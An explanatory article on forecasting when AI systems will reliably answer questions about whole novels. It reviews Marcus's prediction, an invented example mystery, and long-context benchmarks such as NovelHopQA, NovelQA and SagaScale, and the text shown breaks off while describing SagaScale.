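# When will AI systems reliably answer questions about full-length novels? Tests, base rates and forecasts

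## What it would mean for an AI system to read a novel and answer reliably

Reading comprehension is a standard test of artificial intelligence. Researchers give a machine a text, ask it questions, and compare its answers with those of human readers. For a long time the texts were short, often a paragraph or a page. Novels are harder because an ordinary one is about 100,000 words long, the two facts needed to answer a question may be hundreds of pages apart, and much of what a reader learns is implied rather than stated. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now take in a whole novel at once and will answer any question about it, but it is less clear how often they answer correctly.

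In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it. Forecasting sites turned the prediction into questions with closing dates, and their users now think Marcus will very likely be wrong. Judging who is right requires knowing what the prediction means, and Marcus left much of that open.

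### Where the task comes from

Marcus made the prediction in an open letter of 31 May 2022, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Musk, the head of Tesla, had just said that he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029, meaning AI about as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a human mind. Marcus offered a bet and listed five things that AI would still fail to do in 2029, starting with what most people find easy. The first was to follow a film, and the second was to "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations, etc." His only explanation of the second was "Key will be going beyond the literal text". He proposed to agree the ground rules with Musk, who had not replied a week later. A version in the magazine Fortune, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022),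 requires the system to "show a real understanding of the material", which is no easier to measure.

The idea was eight years old by then. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman, posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa, fooled about a third of the judges in a Turing test, the contest in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, largely by dodging their questions. In a radio interview carried by WKNO FM (2014), Marcus called the contest "kind of a gullibility test" and suggested replacing it with the comprehension challenge, in which a program would have to answer questions about any television episode or online video it was shown. One of his sample questions, which a program could not get past with a joke, was why Walter White, the main character of the series *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner killed. He repeats the question in Scientific American's *The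 Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*.

Paritosh and Marcus (2016), in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, extended the challenge to books. They imagined giving a program a spy thriller so new that no study guide to it existed online. The program should be able to answer questions about who leaked the secrets, what the enemy meant to do with them, and why the protagonist flew to Moscow.

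Marcus's letter points to *Rebooting AI*, a book he wrote with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, for what "beyond the literal text" means. The relevant chapter, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* (Marcus and Davis, 2019), works through a scene from the children's book *Farmer Boy*. A boy, Almanzo, has found a wallet and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson slaps a hand to his pocket, shouts that he has, and counts the money twice when he gets it back. The author never says whether Thompson knew his wallet was missing before the boy spoke. Readers can infer that he didn't because they know that people keep wallets in pockets, can drop things without noticing, and check at once when something valuable may be gone, so they understand that Thompson slapped his pocket to check for the wallet.

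People find this easy. In November 2018 Marcus and Davis gave the scene to a leading model and asked four simpler questions. The model got two right, but it named Thompson as the person who found the wallet and, when asked what was in it, replied "counted the money". So they wanted machines to make everyday inferences about people and objects, not to interpret symbolism or apply literary theory.

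The wording became tighter in December 2024, when Marcus made a bet on ten tasks with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms, set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, require "new mainstream novels (without reading reviews etc)" and answers that go beyond the text "in ways that would be clear to ordinary people". These phrases close some of the gaps in the earlier wording.

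### Four questions on one novel

Suppose a publisher brings out a mystery called *The Lock-Keeper*. The moneylender Edwin Pask drowns in a canal one winter night. In chapter 3 Tom Arden, the lock-keeper, tells Inspector Ruth Keel that he was at home watching the ten o'clock news on television. In chapter 19 a grocer complains that a power cut all along the canal, from nine until midnight that night, ruined everything in her freezer. Nobody in the book connects the two remarks. Arden lives alone, yet he has been buying children's cough syrup, and he goes quiet whenever anyone mentions his son-in-law, a violent man whose wife and small son have disappeared. Keel finally discovers that Pask's widow pushed him in. Keel then drops the only evidence, a glove, into the canal and drives home.

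Here are four questions that a tester might ask:

1. **A stated fact.** Where did Arden say he was that night? At home, watching the news. Chapter 3 gives the answer outright.
2. **A joined fact.** Could Arden's story have been true? No, because his television had no power. The answer needs chapters 3 and 19 together.
3. **A motive.** Why did Arden lie? He was hiding his daughter and grandson from her husband. No sentence in the book states this, but an attentive reader will see it.
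4. **An interpretation.** Does the ending present Keel's choice as mercy or as a failure of duty? Good readers will differ, and they can all quote the book in support.

The task plainly covers the stated fact, the joined fact and the motive. Arden's account of where he was is part of the plot, but a system that could answer only such questions would fall short of Marcus's gloss. The gloss is about the joined fact and the motive, which resemble the Almanzo scene except that the clues are hundreds of pages apart. The interpretation seems to fall outside the task, at least under the 2024 wording, because an answer on which ordinary readers disagree is hardly clear to them.

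That border is unclear. Paritosh and Marcus's sample questions include whether the CIA director was good or evil and how the story makes the reader feel, and readers of some thrillers would disagree on both. A tester could still ask about Keel's choice and grade the argument on whether it gets the events right and whether the book supports the reading. But that is a different test from checking an answer against a key, and a model might do well on one and badly on the other.

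### Who sets and marks the questions

Marcus did not name a judge in his letter, so those who later took up the task appointed their own. Marcus and Brundage leave the verdict to a panel that both accept, which may consult whomever it likes and take months. On the prediction site Manifold, vluzko, the creator of *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, will judge it personally, using short questions and answers and no essays. Either arrangement can work, but a different panel or creator could reach the opposite result from the same answers.

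Marcus once co-designed a more systematic method with Paritosh. They held that a test should cover whatever "humans would expect other humans to reasonably learn or infer", and proposed a three-player game to find out what that is for a given book. The reader and the judge have the book, but the guesser does not. The reader and the guesser each answer every question, and the judge tries to tell which of the unsigned answers came from the reader. Each question and its answers then go up on a shared board, so the guesser gradually learns the story. Once the judge can do no better than chance, the board holds enough for someone to pass as having read the book, and its contents become raw material for the test. The result depends on who plays, since schoolchildren and doctors would fill the board differently. The method is attractive for a short story, but a 400-page novel could take a very large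 number of rounds, and Marcus did not propose it again in 2022 or 2024.

Answers can be hard to mark even when the questions are only about events. In *Wuthering Heights*, the lodger Lockwood at first takes the young woman of the house for his landlord's wife, then learns that she is the landlord's widowed daughter-in-law. A careful reader asked what Lockwood learns about her when they first meet might give the mistake, the correction or both, and an answer key that accepted only one of these would mark some good readers wrong. The obvious remedy is to put the questions to people first, collect their answers, and decide which ones count before giving any model the book. This also produces a human baseline, the score of people who took the same test under stated conditions.

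Marcus told Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview for a computing society's magazine, that language models follow films "nowhere near as reliably as the average person". The average person is a usable standard for a two-hour film, but for a long novel that standard depends heavily on the conditions under which the person answers. The average person who finished the novel last week has forgotten the grocer's freezer, but would probably find it with the book open and an afternoon to spare. Nobody has said whether an AI system must match the person answering from memory or the one with the book open.

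No one gives a number for "reliably" either. Marcus and Brundage set none for novels, although in the same bet they set a mark of 20 papers out of 20 for turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. A reasonable reading of "reliably" is that the system gets nearly every question right, and still does when the questions are repeated or reworded. A high average score is a weaker achievement because it can hide many wrong answers.

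Marcus and Davis tested the effect of wording on Google Talk to Books, a 2018 search tool covering 100,000 volumes. When they asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the twenty results named Judas. When they changed "30 pieces of silver" to "30 coins", only a tenth of the results did. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did. Current models are far better than that tool, but asking the same question in several ways is still an easy check on whether an answer is based on the story or on a lucky match of words.

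### Which novels count

Language models learn from enormous collections of text that include many famous novels, along with study guides, reviews and student essays about them. A model asked about *Macbeth* can answer from memory without looking at the play. Researchers call it contamination when the test book, its questions or commentary on it were already in the training data. One way to detect contamination is to ask the same questions without supplying the text. If the score without the text, called the closed-book score, is close to the score with it, the test has measured little reading.

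New books avoid most of the problem, so Marcus and Brundage insist on them, and vluzko plans to use a novel published after the model's training. Training data is now so recent that a book must be only months old to count as new. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for one of the leading models of 2026, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. A novel published that autumn would be new to the model, provided the model could not look up reviews on the web. Once the book and its reviews enter the training data of later models, a tester who wants to compare those models fairly needs another book.

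A model can still take shortcuts when a novel is new. If it was trained on thousands of mysteries, it may guess that the widow did it, as an experienced human reader would, and a sequel has characters it already knows. One user of the Manifold market thought it would be a long time before an AI could answer intelligently who the protagonist of Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire* is, a question critics also dispute. The 2024 wording excludes such books by requiring a "mainstream" novel, while the 2022 wording covers any novel.

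### Length, and whether the system must read every page

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. A convenient working figure is 130,000 tokens for 100,000 words, toward the lower end of what Google's range implies. The context window is the most tokens a model can take in at once, and it has to hold the book, the question and usually the answer.

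| Novel | Words | Tokens, working figure | Tokens, Google's range | Share of a 1-million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (about the length of *The Great Gatsby*) | 50,000 | 65,000 | 63,000–83,000 | 6.5% |
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 130,000 | 125,000–167,000 | 13% |
| Very long (about *War and Peace* in English) | 560,000 | 728,000 | 700,000–933,000 | 73% |

The share in the last column uses the working figure. Leading models now have context windows of about this size. Anthropic lists 1 million tokens for *Claude Fable 5.1*, and OpenAI lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Google's Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576, according to AI Toolbox (2026), a software company's blog. Ordinary novels fit several times over. *War and Peace* probably fits, though at the top of Google's range it would exceed GPT-6 Astra's input limit by about 11,000 tokens. Only something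 like Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, at well over a million words, is clearly too long. A model would have to work through it in stages and keep notes, which Anthropic reports improves Claude Fable 5's output on long tasks.

The chatbots that most people use can have smaller context windows. AI Toolbox reports that the Gemini app offers 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, about half of *The Great Gatsby*. Paid Claude plans offer 200,000 to 1 million tokens, depending on the model, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* When someone uploads a novel to a free app and gets a poor answer, the model may not have received most of the book.

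In full-text reading, the model receives the whole book along with the question. The older alternative is retrieval, in which software searches the book for passages that resemble the question and gives the model only those. Retrieval is cheaper, and it was unavoidable when context windows were too small to hold a novel. Google Cloud's *Long context* now advises developers to start by putting everything into the window.

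Retrieval does well when a single passage states the answer, but tends to fail when the answer depends on combining passages. A search for Arden's evening will turn up his statement to the inspector, but will probably miss the grocer's complaint about her freezer, which mentions neither Arden nor television. Marcus and Davis ran into the same problem when they asked Talk to Books for the seven Horcruxes, the hidden magical objects of the Harry Potter series. It returned no list, perhaps because no book in its index gave them all in one place. Agentic retrieval, in which the model runs several rounds of searches itself, can get further. After reading Arden's alibi, the model can search for everything else that happened that night and find the power cut.

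It is debatable whether a system that searches a novel counts as reading it. The word "read" suggests the whole book, and vluzko will give the model the whole book. But Marcus and Brundage do not forbid searching within the text, and they allow some tailoring of a system to the task. Human readers leaf back through a novel to check a detail, so it would be odd to deny a machine the same help. Searching works less well for questions that no passage answers. For example, a fair question about *The Lock-Keeper* is whether anyone besides Keel ever learns what the widow did. To answer "no" with confidence, a system has to have covered every page on which someone might have found out.

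## Experiments that vary the length of the text

To find out why a model gets a question about a novel wrong, researchers keep the question fixed and change how much text surrounds the answer. The model may be unable to make the inference at all, or it may make it easily when the clues are on one page but miss it when they are somewhere in a 400-page book.

To test the effect of length, a tester could ask a model whether Tom Arden's alibi in *The Lock-Keeper* could be true. The tester would first give the model only two passages, Arden's statement to the inspector and the grocer's complaint about her freezer, then three chapters containing them, and finally the whole book. If a model usually gets such questions right from the passages and often gets them wrong from the book, the extra text is causing the errors. The difference between the two scores measures how much the extra text lowers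 accuracy.

### Finding a planted sentence

The easiest version of the experiment to run is the planted-fact test, which doesn't require a story. The tester inserts a sentence into a long, unrelated document and asks a question that only that sentence answers. Greg Kamradt's Needle in a Haystack (2023), which uses essays by the investor Paul Graham as filler, became the standard version. Testers can make the document any length, put the sentence anywhere in it, and run and mark thousands of trials automatically. By 2025 leading models scored close to 100%, and many people concluded that models could handle long documents.

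*Context Rot* (2025), by the retrieval software company Chroma, tested that conclusion on 18 models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models. It used eight text lengths and put the planted sentence in eleven positions. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the planted answer was to write every week.

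Chroma wrote eight versions of each planted answer, some closer to the wording of the question than others. In short texts, the better models found even the versions with distant wording. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the wording was distant. The question and answer had not changed, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop. The position of the planted answer in the text made no notable difference.

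The next test added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but do not answer the question. In one, a college professor recommends writing every day. In another, the advice comes from a high school classmate. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, especially in long texts. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

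All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the filler's sentences into random order than when it left the essays intact. This is odd, because one would expect a stray sentence about a classmate to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma has no explanation. The result is slightly discouraging for novels, which are coherent for hundreds of pages.

Chroma also ran a more natural test, using 306 questions about long chat histories. The full histories averaged 113,000 tokens, a little less than an ordinary novel, and the relevant parts alone averaged about 300. Every model did better with the relevant parts alone. In one history, the user mentioned attending a gardening workshop and, six days later, planting tomato saplings. When asked how many days had passed between the two, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates. Letting models reason before answering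 raised their scores on both versions, but they still scored lower on the full histories.

Chroma works on retrieval, so it has some interest in finding that models do worse on long inputs. But it published its code, and the direction of the result was the same across four companies' models. The study's age is a more serious limit, since it dates from July 2025 and models have improved a great deal since then.

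### NoLiMa, MRCR and GraphWalks

A standard planted-fact question shares words with its answer, so a model can answer it by matching those words. The NoLiMa test, also from 2025, avoids this overlap. Chroma quotes an item in which the question is "Which character has been to Helsinki?" and the planted sentence is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." To answer, a model needs the outside fact that Kiasma is in Helsinki and must infer that Yuki has been there. Chroma reports that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs need outside knowledge of this kind, and objects that the test therefore mixes knowledge with reading. That is a fair objection to a single score but a weaker one to a comparison across lengths, because a model has the same outside knowledge whether the text is short or long.

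MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, tests whether a model can tell near-identical passages apart. Suppose a user asks for a poem about rain four times during a very long conversation, in between requests for poems about snow and essays about rain. At the end, the user asks the model to repeat the third poem about rain. The difficulty is in keeping count, since a poem about rain is easy to find. Similarly, if Inspector Keel interviews Arden three times in a novel, a reader may need to know what Arden said the second time.

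In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of links between meaningless strings of characters. A tiny version might have four links: 3fa9 to c07e, c07e to 81bd, 3fa9 to 5d22, and e614 to 81bd. One kind of question requires a breadth-first search, which means following every link outward one step at a time. For example, the only string exactly two steps from 3fa9 is 81bd, reached through c07e. The other kind requires finding a string's "parents", the strings that link directly to it. The parents of 81bd are c07e and e614. In the real test, the list fills the context window.

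As Chroma points out, a longer list in GraphWalks is also a bigger network to search, so a lower score may reflect a harder problem rather than the added length. This matters most for the breadth-first search, where missing one link can mean missing everything beyond it. Finding parents is closer to a pure test of length, because the model still checks each link for one string, and there are just more links.

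### The newest scores by length

The best published figures for recent models come from their developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (9 June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives GraphWalks scores at 256,000 tokens, about the length of two ordinary novels, and at 1 million tokens, well over the length of *War and Peace*. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

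| Model | Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | Breadth-first search, 1 million | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

These are F1 scores, which are not the percentage of questions answered correctly. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the right answers that the model found:

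F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the correct list has ten strings and the model returns ten, two of them wrong, its F1 score is 80%. A model could therefore average 91% and still make at least one mistake on a large share of the questions.

Each Claude score is an average of five runs. On the parents questions at 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 missed one string on one problem in four of the runs and nothing in the fifth. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less exact because its figures come from OpenAI, while Anthropic reworded the search question and changed how it scores questions whose correct answer is an empty list. Outsiders cannot repeat the 1-million-token runs through Anthropic's public interface because the problems exceed its limit.

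Progress came earlier on MRCR. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking became the first model to score nearly 100% on the version with four look-alike items, at lengths up to 256,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*.

After June 2026 Anthropic stopped featuring GraphWalks. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, contains only ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program's source code from the compiled program and its documentation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, also has only ProgramBench in that section and reports a score of 87.6%. Anthropic's reason is that the tasks use up to the full million tokens and resemble what customers do. That is sensible for a company that sells coding tools, but the score mixes reading with programming,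 and ProgramBench has no short version for comparison. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), also leads with professional, scientific and coding work. The GraphWalks figures therefore cover models slightly older than the current leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well do better.

Very little of *Context Rot* is still true for finding exact strings at the length of an ordinary novel. Mythos 5 makes almost no errors at twice that length, and GPT-5.2 could already tell four look-alikes apart. Following links step by step still gets worse between 256,000 and 1 million tokens, by 12 points for Mythos 5, although part of that drop is due to the larger network of links. These tests differ from Chroma's, however. The models of 2025 declined fastest when the answer used different words from the question. A string such as 81bd has only one spelling,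 so the newer scores are little evidence of whether that weakness has gone.

### The same experiment with stories

Fiction.liveBench is closer to a test of ordinary reading. It uses stories from Fiction.live, a site where amateur writers publish and discuss their work. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the test has 36 questions about 30 stories. Each story comes in several versions, from the original down to nearly the shortest text that still contains the key details. The questions are about what characters know and believe, the order of events, and things the author only implies. Unlike filler from Paul Graham's essays, the surrounding text comes from the same story as the answer and contains the same people and places.

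Whoever shortens the story has to decide which details are key, which is part of what a reader is supposed to work out. If the grocer's freezer is still in an abridged *Lock-Keeper*, the model has a large hint that the freezer matters. The difference in results between the short and long versions therefore reflects both the added length and the loss of the editor's help.

The test is also small. Each score is based on 36 questions, so one question is worth almost 3 percentage points. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, chance will often move its score by 5 points in either direction. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 92%, or about eight wrong answers per 100 questions. Fiction.liveBench is therefore too small to establish that a model is reliable, though it can identify models whose accuracy collapses in long stories.

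*NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 4,000 questions and varied both the length of the text and the number of facts that a model has to combine. The texts were continuous excerpts of 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens from 83 out-of-copyright novels, so the longest are about the size of an ordinary novel. GPT-4o first wrote a question from one paragraph. The researchers then added a second paragraph that shared a character, place or object with the first, and GPT-4o rewrote the question so that it needed both. They repeated this until some questions needed four paragraphs.

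They also tested the models with only the paragraphs needed to answer each question. The table shows the average accuracy of seven models: o1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Facts to join | Needed paragraphs only | 64,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | 86.4% | 83.5% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 79.5% | 76.5% | 73.5% |
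| 3 | 93.5% | 77.1% | 74.7% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 93.2% | 73.8% | 71.9% | 68.9% |

Models score only 1 point lower on questions that join four facts than on questions that use one when the paragraphs are side by side, but almost 13 points lower when the paragraphs are scattered through 64,000 tokens. So these models could combine the facts well enough but had trouble finding them all. This is the clearest evidence that length and difficulty compound each other, and that a test with one planted fact will miss much of the problem.

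The true cost of length is larger than the table suggests. Before running the long versions, Gupta and colleagues threw out every question that any of the seven models had missed with only the needed paragraphs. The questions that remained were ones that all the models could answer, so the starting point for the other three columns is effectively 100%. A loss of 14 points on one-fact questions had already happened by 64,000 tokens, and doubling the length cost less than 5 more. (A little of that loss is luck, since a model may answer correctly once and fail on a second try at any length.)

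The average score on four-fact questions was 74%. If a model missed each fact independently, a score of 86% on one-fact questions would imply only about 56% on four-fact questions. The misses may cluster in certain questions, or some four-fact questions may need fewer than four facts. Ten undergraduates checked a sample and judged that about 95% of the questions needed exactly the stated number of facts, which favors clustering.

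The best models scored above average, but their scores still fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 92% on one fact at 64,000 tokens to 79% on four facts at 128,000. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o wrote the questions and GPT-4.1 marked the answers. Questions that GPT-4o builds from a few paragraphs are also likely to be about stated facts, and few would be as indirect as asking why Arden lied.

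### Forty novels and no answer key

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested models on entire novels. It used 40 out-of-copyright books, ten in each of four length groups. The models had to summarize the plot in one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story. The paper concludes that none of the seven models kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, which is half the length of an ordinary novel. If this were generally true, anyone betting against Marcus would be more likely to lose.

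The researchers had no correct answers to compare against, because paying people to annotate 40 novels would have cost too much. Instead, they had each model process every chapter separately, combined the results, and measured on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely the model's answer from the whole book matched the combined one. The score therefore measures how consistent a model's answers are between the two methods. A model could score well despite misreading every chapter in the same way, and it could lose marks for understanding the book better as a whole than in pieces.

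| Model | Release listed in the paper | Plot: novels under 32,000 tokens | Plot: longest novels | Locations: novels under 32,000 tokens | Locations: longest novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V3 | February 2025 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
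| Mistral Small 3.1 | March 2025 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 27b | April 2025 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3 32b | April 2025 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The longest novels are those over 128,000 tokens for the first four models, and those between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens for the last three, which have smaller context windows.

The main conclusion doesn't fit the results for plot summaries. GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.0 Flash summarized the longest novels about as consistently as the shortest. Other models became much less consistent as the novels got longer. Gemma 3 27b's score fell below 0.25, which is what two of its summaries paired at random would score.

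Every model's scores for characters' locations fell as novels got longer, but they started very low. Even on novels under 32,000 tokens, no model scored above 0.25. The fall from 0.17 to 0.09 is hard to interpret when a model's two lists of locations barely agree for a short book. The model may have lost track of the characters, or the list stitched together from single chapters may have been poor to begin with. A model reading one chapter at a time can easily get the location wrong for a character who leaves for London in chapter 4 and is never seen again.

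The time estimates are an even weaker test of reading. Hamilton and colleagues also ran the tasks with only the title and author, and the models estimated the elapsed time just as well as they had with the full text. Their summaries got worse by about a third, and their location scores dropped to near zero. The models evidently remembered some of the plots from training, which is a common problem in tests that use famous old novels.

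Long novels tend to have more characters and subplots than short ones, so they would be harder to keep straight even for a reader with perfect memory. This is another weakness of comparing short novels with long ones, and it affects any question set that sorts its results by book length. One part of the experiment avoids the problem by holding the task fixed. The researchers asked about only the first quarter, half or three quarters of a book, and supplied either the whole book or just that part. Scores were higher when the rest was cut, most of all when the question was about a small part of a long book. Some of the gain may come from no longer having to work out where that part ends. Still, the result suggests that irrelevant chapters lower scores, as irrelevant essays did in Chroma's tests.

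### Why planted-fact scores were a poor guide to novels

In 2024 and 2025, a model could find almost any sentence planted in a text and still do badly on tests about books. Hamilton and colleagues cite the starkest case, NoCha, a test written by readers of recent novels. Models with downloadable weights did little better than guessing on it. Several differences between the tasks help explain the gap.

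A test can't show which model is better when all of them score near 100%. GPT-4 and other early models with long context windows had done poorly at finding planted facts, which gave developers a reason to work on the problem. Once they had solved it, all the leading models scored about the same on that test, however much their ability to read long texts differed.

A planted fact also has no similar passages around it. Nothing else in Paul Graham's essays is about a classmate's advice, so a model that finds the sentence has the answer. *The Lock-Keeper* mentions Arden on perhaps a hundred pages, and most of them are what Chroma calls distractors, close to the question without answering it, while the grocer's complaint never names him. NovelHopQA suggests how much this lowers accuracy when a question needs several passages like the grocer's complaint.

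Planted-fact tests also treat the inserted statement as true and count it as the correct answer. In a novel, characters lie and make mistakes, and a fact from chapter 2 may no longer hold by chapter 30. A model that reported that Arden spent the evening in front of the television would pass a planted-fact test but misread the mystery. It could make a similar error by accepting Lockwood's mistake about the young woman in *Wuthering Heights*. To avoid these errors, a model has to keep revising its account of events as the story goes on, which no planted-fact test measures.

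The tests were still useful, because a model that can't find a sentence when the question nearly repeats it has no chance of answering the freezer question. But people mistakenly treated passing as enough to show that a model could answer questions like that one.

### Questions with no short version

These experiments have established that length alone reduced accuracy in the models of 2024 and 2025, including the best ones. Newer GraphWalks and MRCR scores make it likely that this loss is now much smaller at the length of an ordinary novel. Even if the loss disappears, a model will read a book only as well as it reads a page. A model that misunderstands why Arden lied when given only the three relevant scenes will also misunderstand it when given the full book, so its score will be the same at every length.

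The design also works poorly for the questions that most need a whole novel. It works for the alibi because a tester can cut the book down to two passages without changing the question. That isn't possible when the question is whether anyone besides Keel ever learns what the widow did, because removing half the pages may change the correct answer from "no" to "unknown". Chroma mentions a test called AbsenceBench, in which models had to detect that a piece of text was missing, and they also got worse at this as the input grew. But a tester had deleted that text from a document, while the question about Keel concerns a scene that the author chose never to write. To find out whether a model can answer it, someone has to give the model the entire novel and already know the answer.

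## Question sets built on published novels

Testing a model on a whole novel requires questions with known answers, and normally someone has to read several hundred pages to write them. Using published novels reduces this work, because Wikipedia has already summarized them and plenty of people know them well. But models have often been trained on the same books and summaries. Most of these tests try to improve on the previous test's reference answers, keep memorization from affecting the score, or both.

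### NarrativeQA and its repairs

In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017), Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues wanted questions that drew on several parts of a story, with answers people had written in their own words. They gave annotators Wikipedia summaries to work from. According to *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021), the set covers 783 books and 789 film scripts, which average 62,000 words and have 30 questions each.

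Questions written from a summary tend to be about the main plot and to need distant parts of the book, because one sentence of a summary can cover three chapters. But the summary also contains the answers, in a page or two. *ReadTwice* (2021) points out that models could score high on NarrativeQA if given the summary instead of the book. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, used only the summaries. Some old NarrativeQA scores therefore measure how well a model understands a short Wikipedia summary, not a full book.

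NarrativeQA's summaries don't always match the texts. *L-Eval* (2023), which reused some of the questions, had to correct cases where a question's main character never appears in the document. *Storyline Trees* (Ou and Lapata, 2026) describes LiteraryQA, from 2025, as a cleaned version of NarrativeQA. Cleaning removes bad questions, but the books are still well-known works from Project Gutenberg that any large model has probably seen.

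### Changed names and student annotators

In *∞BENCH*, usually called InfiniteBench, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to keep models from answering from memory. Annotators replaced the main characters' names with unrelated ones throughout each novel, then wrote questions that no single passage answers, such as "How much money in total did A spend on lunch?" or what color dress A wore when she met B for the second time. The novels averaged almost 190,000 tokens.

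Changing the characters' names does little to disguise the novels. One sample item opens with a chapter called "The InGen Incident" and asks which dinosaur attacked a character named Ernie, so anyone who knows *Jurassic Park* will recognize it. In another, the Ramsays of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* have become the Bronwyns, but the boy still wants to go to the lighthouse. A model that remembers the plot only has to match the new names to the original characters.

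In early 2024, GPT-4 found a planted five-digit number in these long inputs every time, but correctly answered only 67% of the four-option questions about the novels. The best model, Kimi-Chat, got 72%. About a year later, the multiple-choice version was nearly saturated. Mai and Attia report in *HELM Long Context* that GPT-4.1 scored 97% and ten other models scored between 72% and 92%. They used books of up to 128,000 words but asked only 100 questions, so GPT-4.1's true accuracy could be between about 92% and 99%.

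Having four options to choose from makes a question much easier. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *NovelQA*, measured the effect by asking the same questions with and without options:

| Model | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.8% | 46.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 71.1% | 53.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 66.8% | 46.0% |

Lucky guesses explain only about half of GPT-4's gain from seeing the answer options. If it answered 46.9% of the questions correctly and guessed the rest at random, it would score 60% with options. The other 12 points presumably come from the options themselves, since a model given four names can look for those names and rule some out. A score of 97% with options is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of a system's ability to answer in its own words.

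NovelQA was also the first of these sets to rely on people who knew the books. Its 2,305 questions cover 89 novels, 24 of them still in copyright. The annotators, mostly university students of English, picked novels they had already read and wrote 20 to 30 questions on each, with the supporting passages. Three of the researchers then checked all the submissions and rejected about a fifth. The researchers keep the answers private so that developers can't train on them.

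Wang and colleagues made the questions deliberately hard. Before writing them, they tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 and found that both did badly on information spread over several chapters and on details that don't matter to the main theme. They designed question templates around those weaknesses, and half of the questions come from these templates. GPT-4 answered 64% of the questions that need one piece of evidence correctly, and 33% of those that need several.

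The early scores are also too low because the researchers cut off the end of any novel that didn't fit in a model's input. The books averaged over 200,000 tokens, and GPT-4 could take 128,000. They report that accuracy fell when the evidence lay beyond the first 100,000 tokens, but for GPT-4 some of that evidence had been cut.

### How SagaScale gets its questions

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) returns to encyclopedia pages as a source, but uses models to write the questions and do much of the checking. It has 1,124 questions on 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. The English books average more than 250,000 tokens, about twice the length of an ordinary novel.

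For each book, the researchers took the plot sections of its page on Wikipedia or Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia. A model split each section into short statements, and a search found the three passages in the novel closest to each statement. The model DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a question using both the encyclopedia section and the passages. The question had to depend on more than one passage and have a single answer that was a number, a name or a short phrase.

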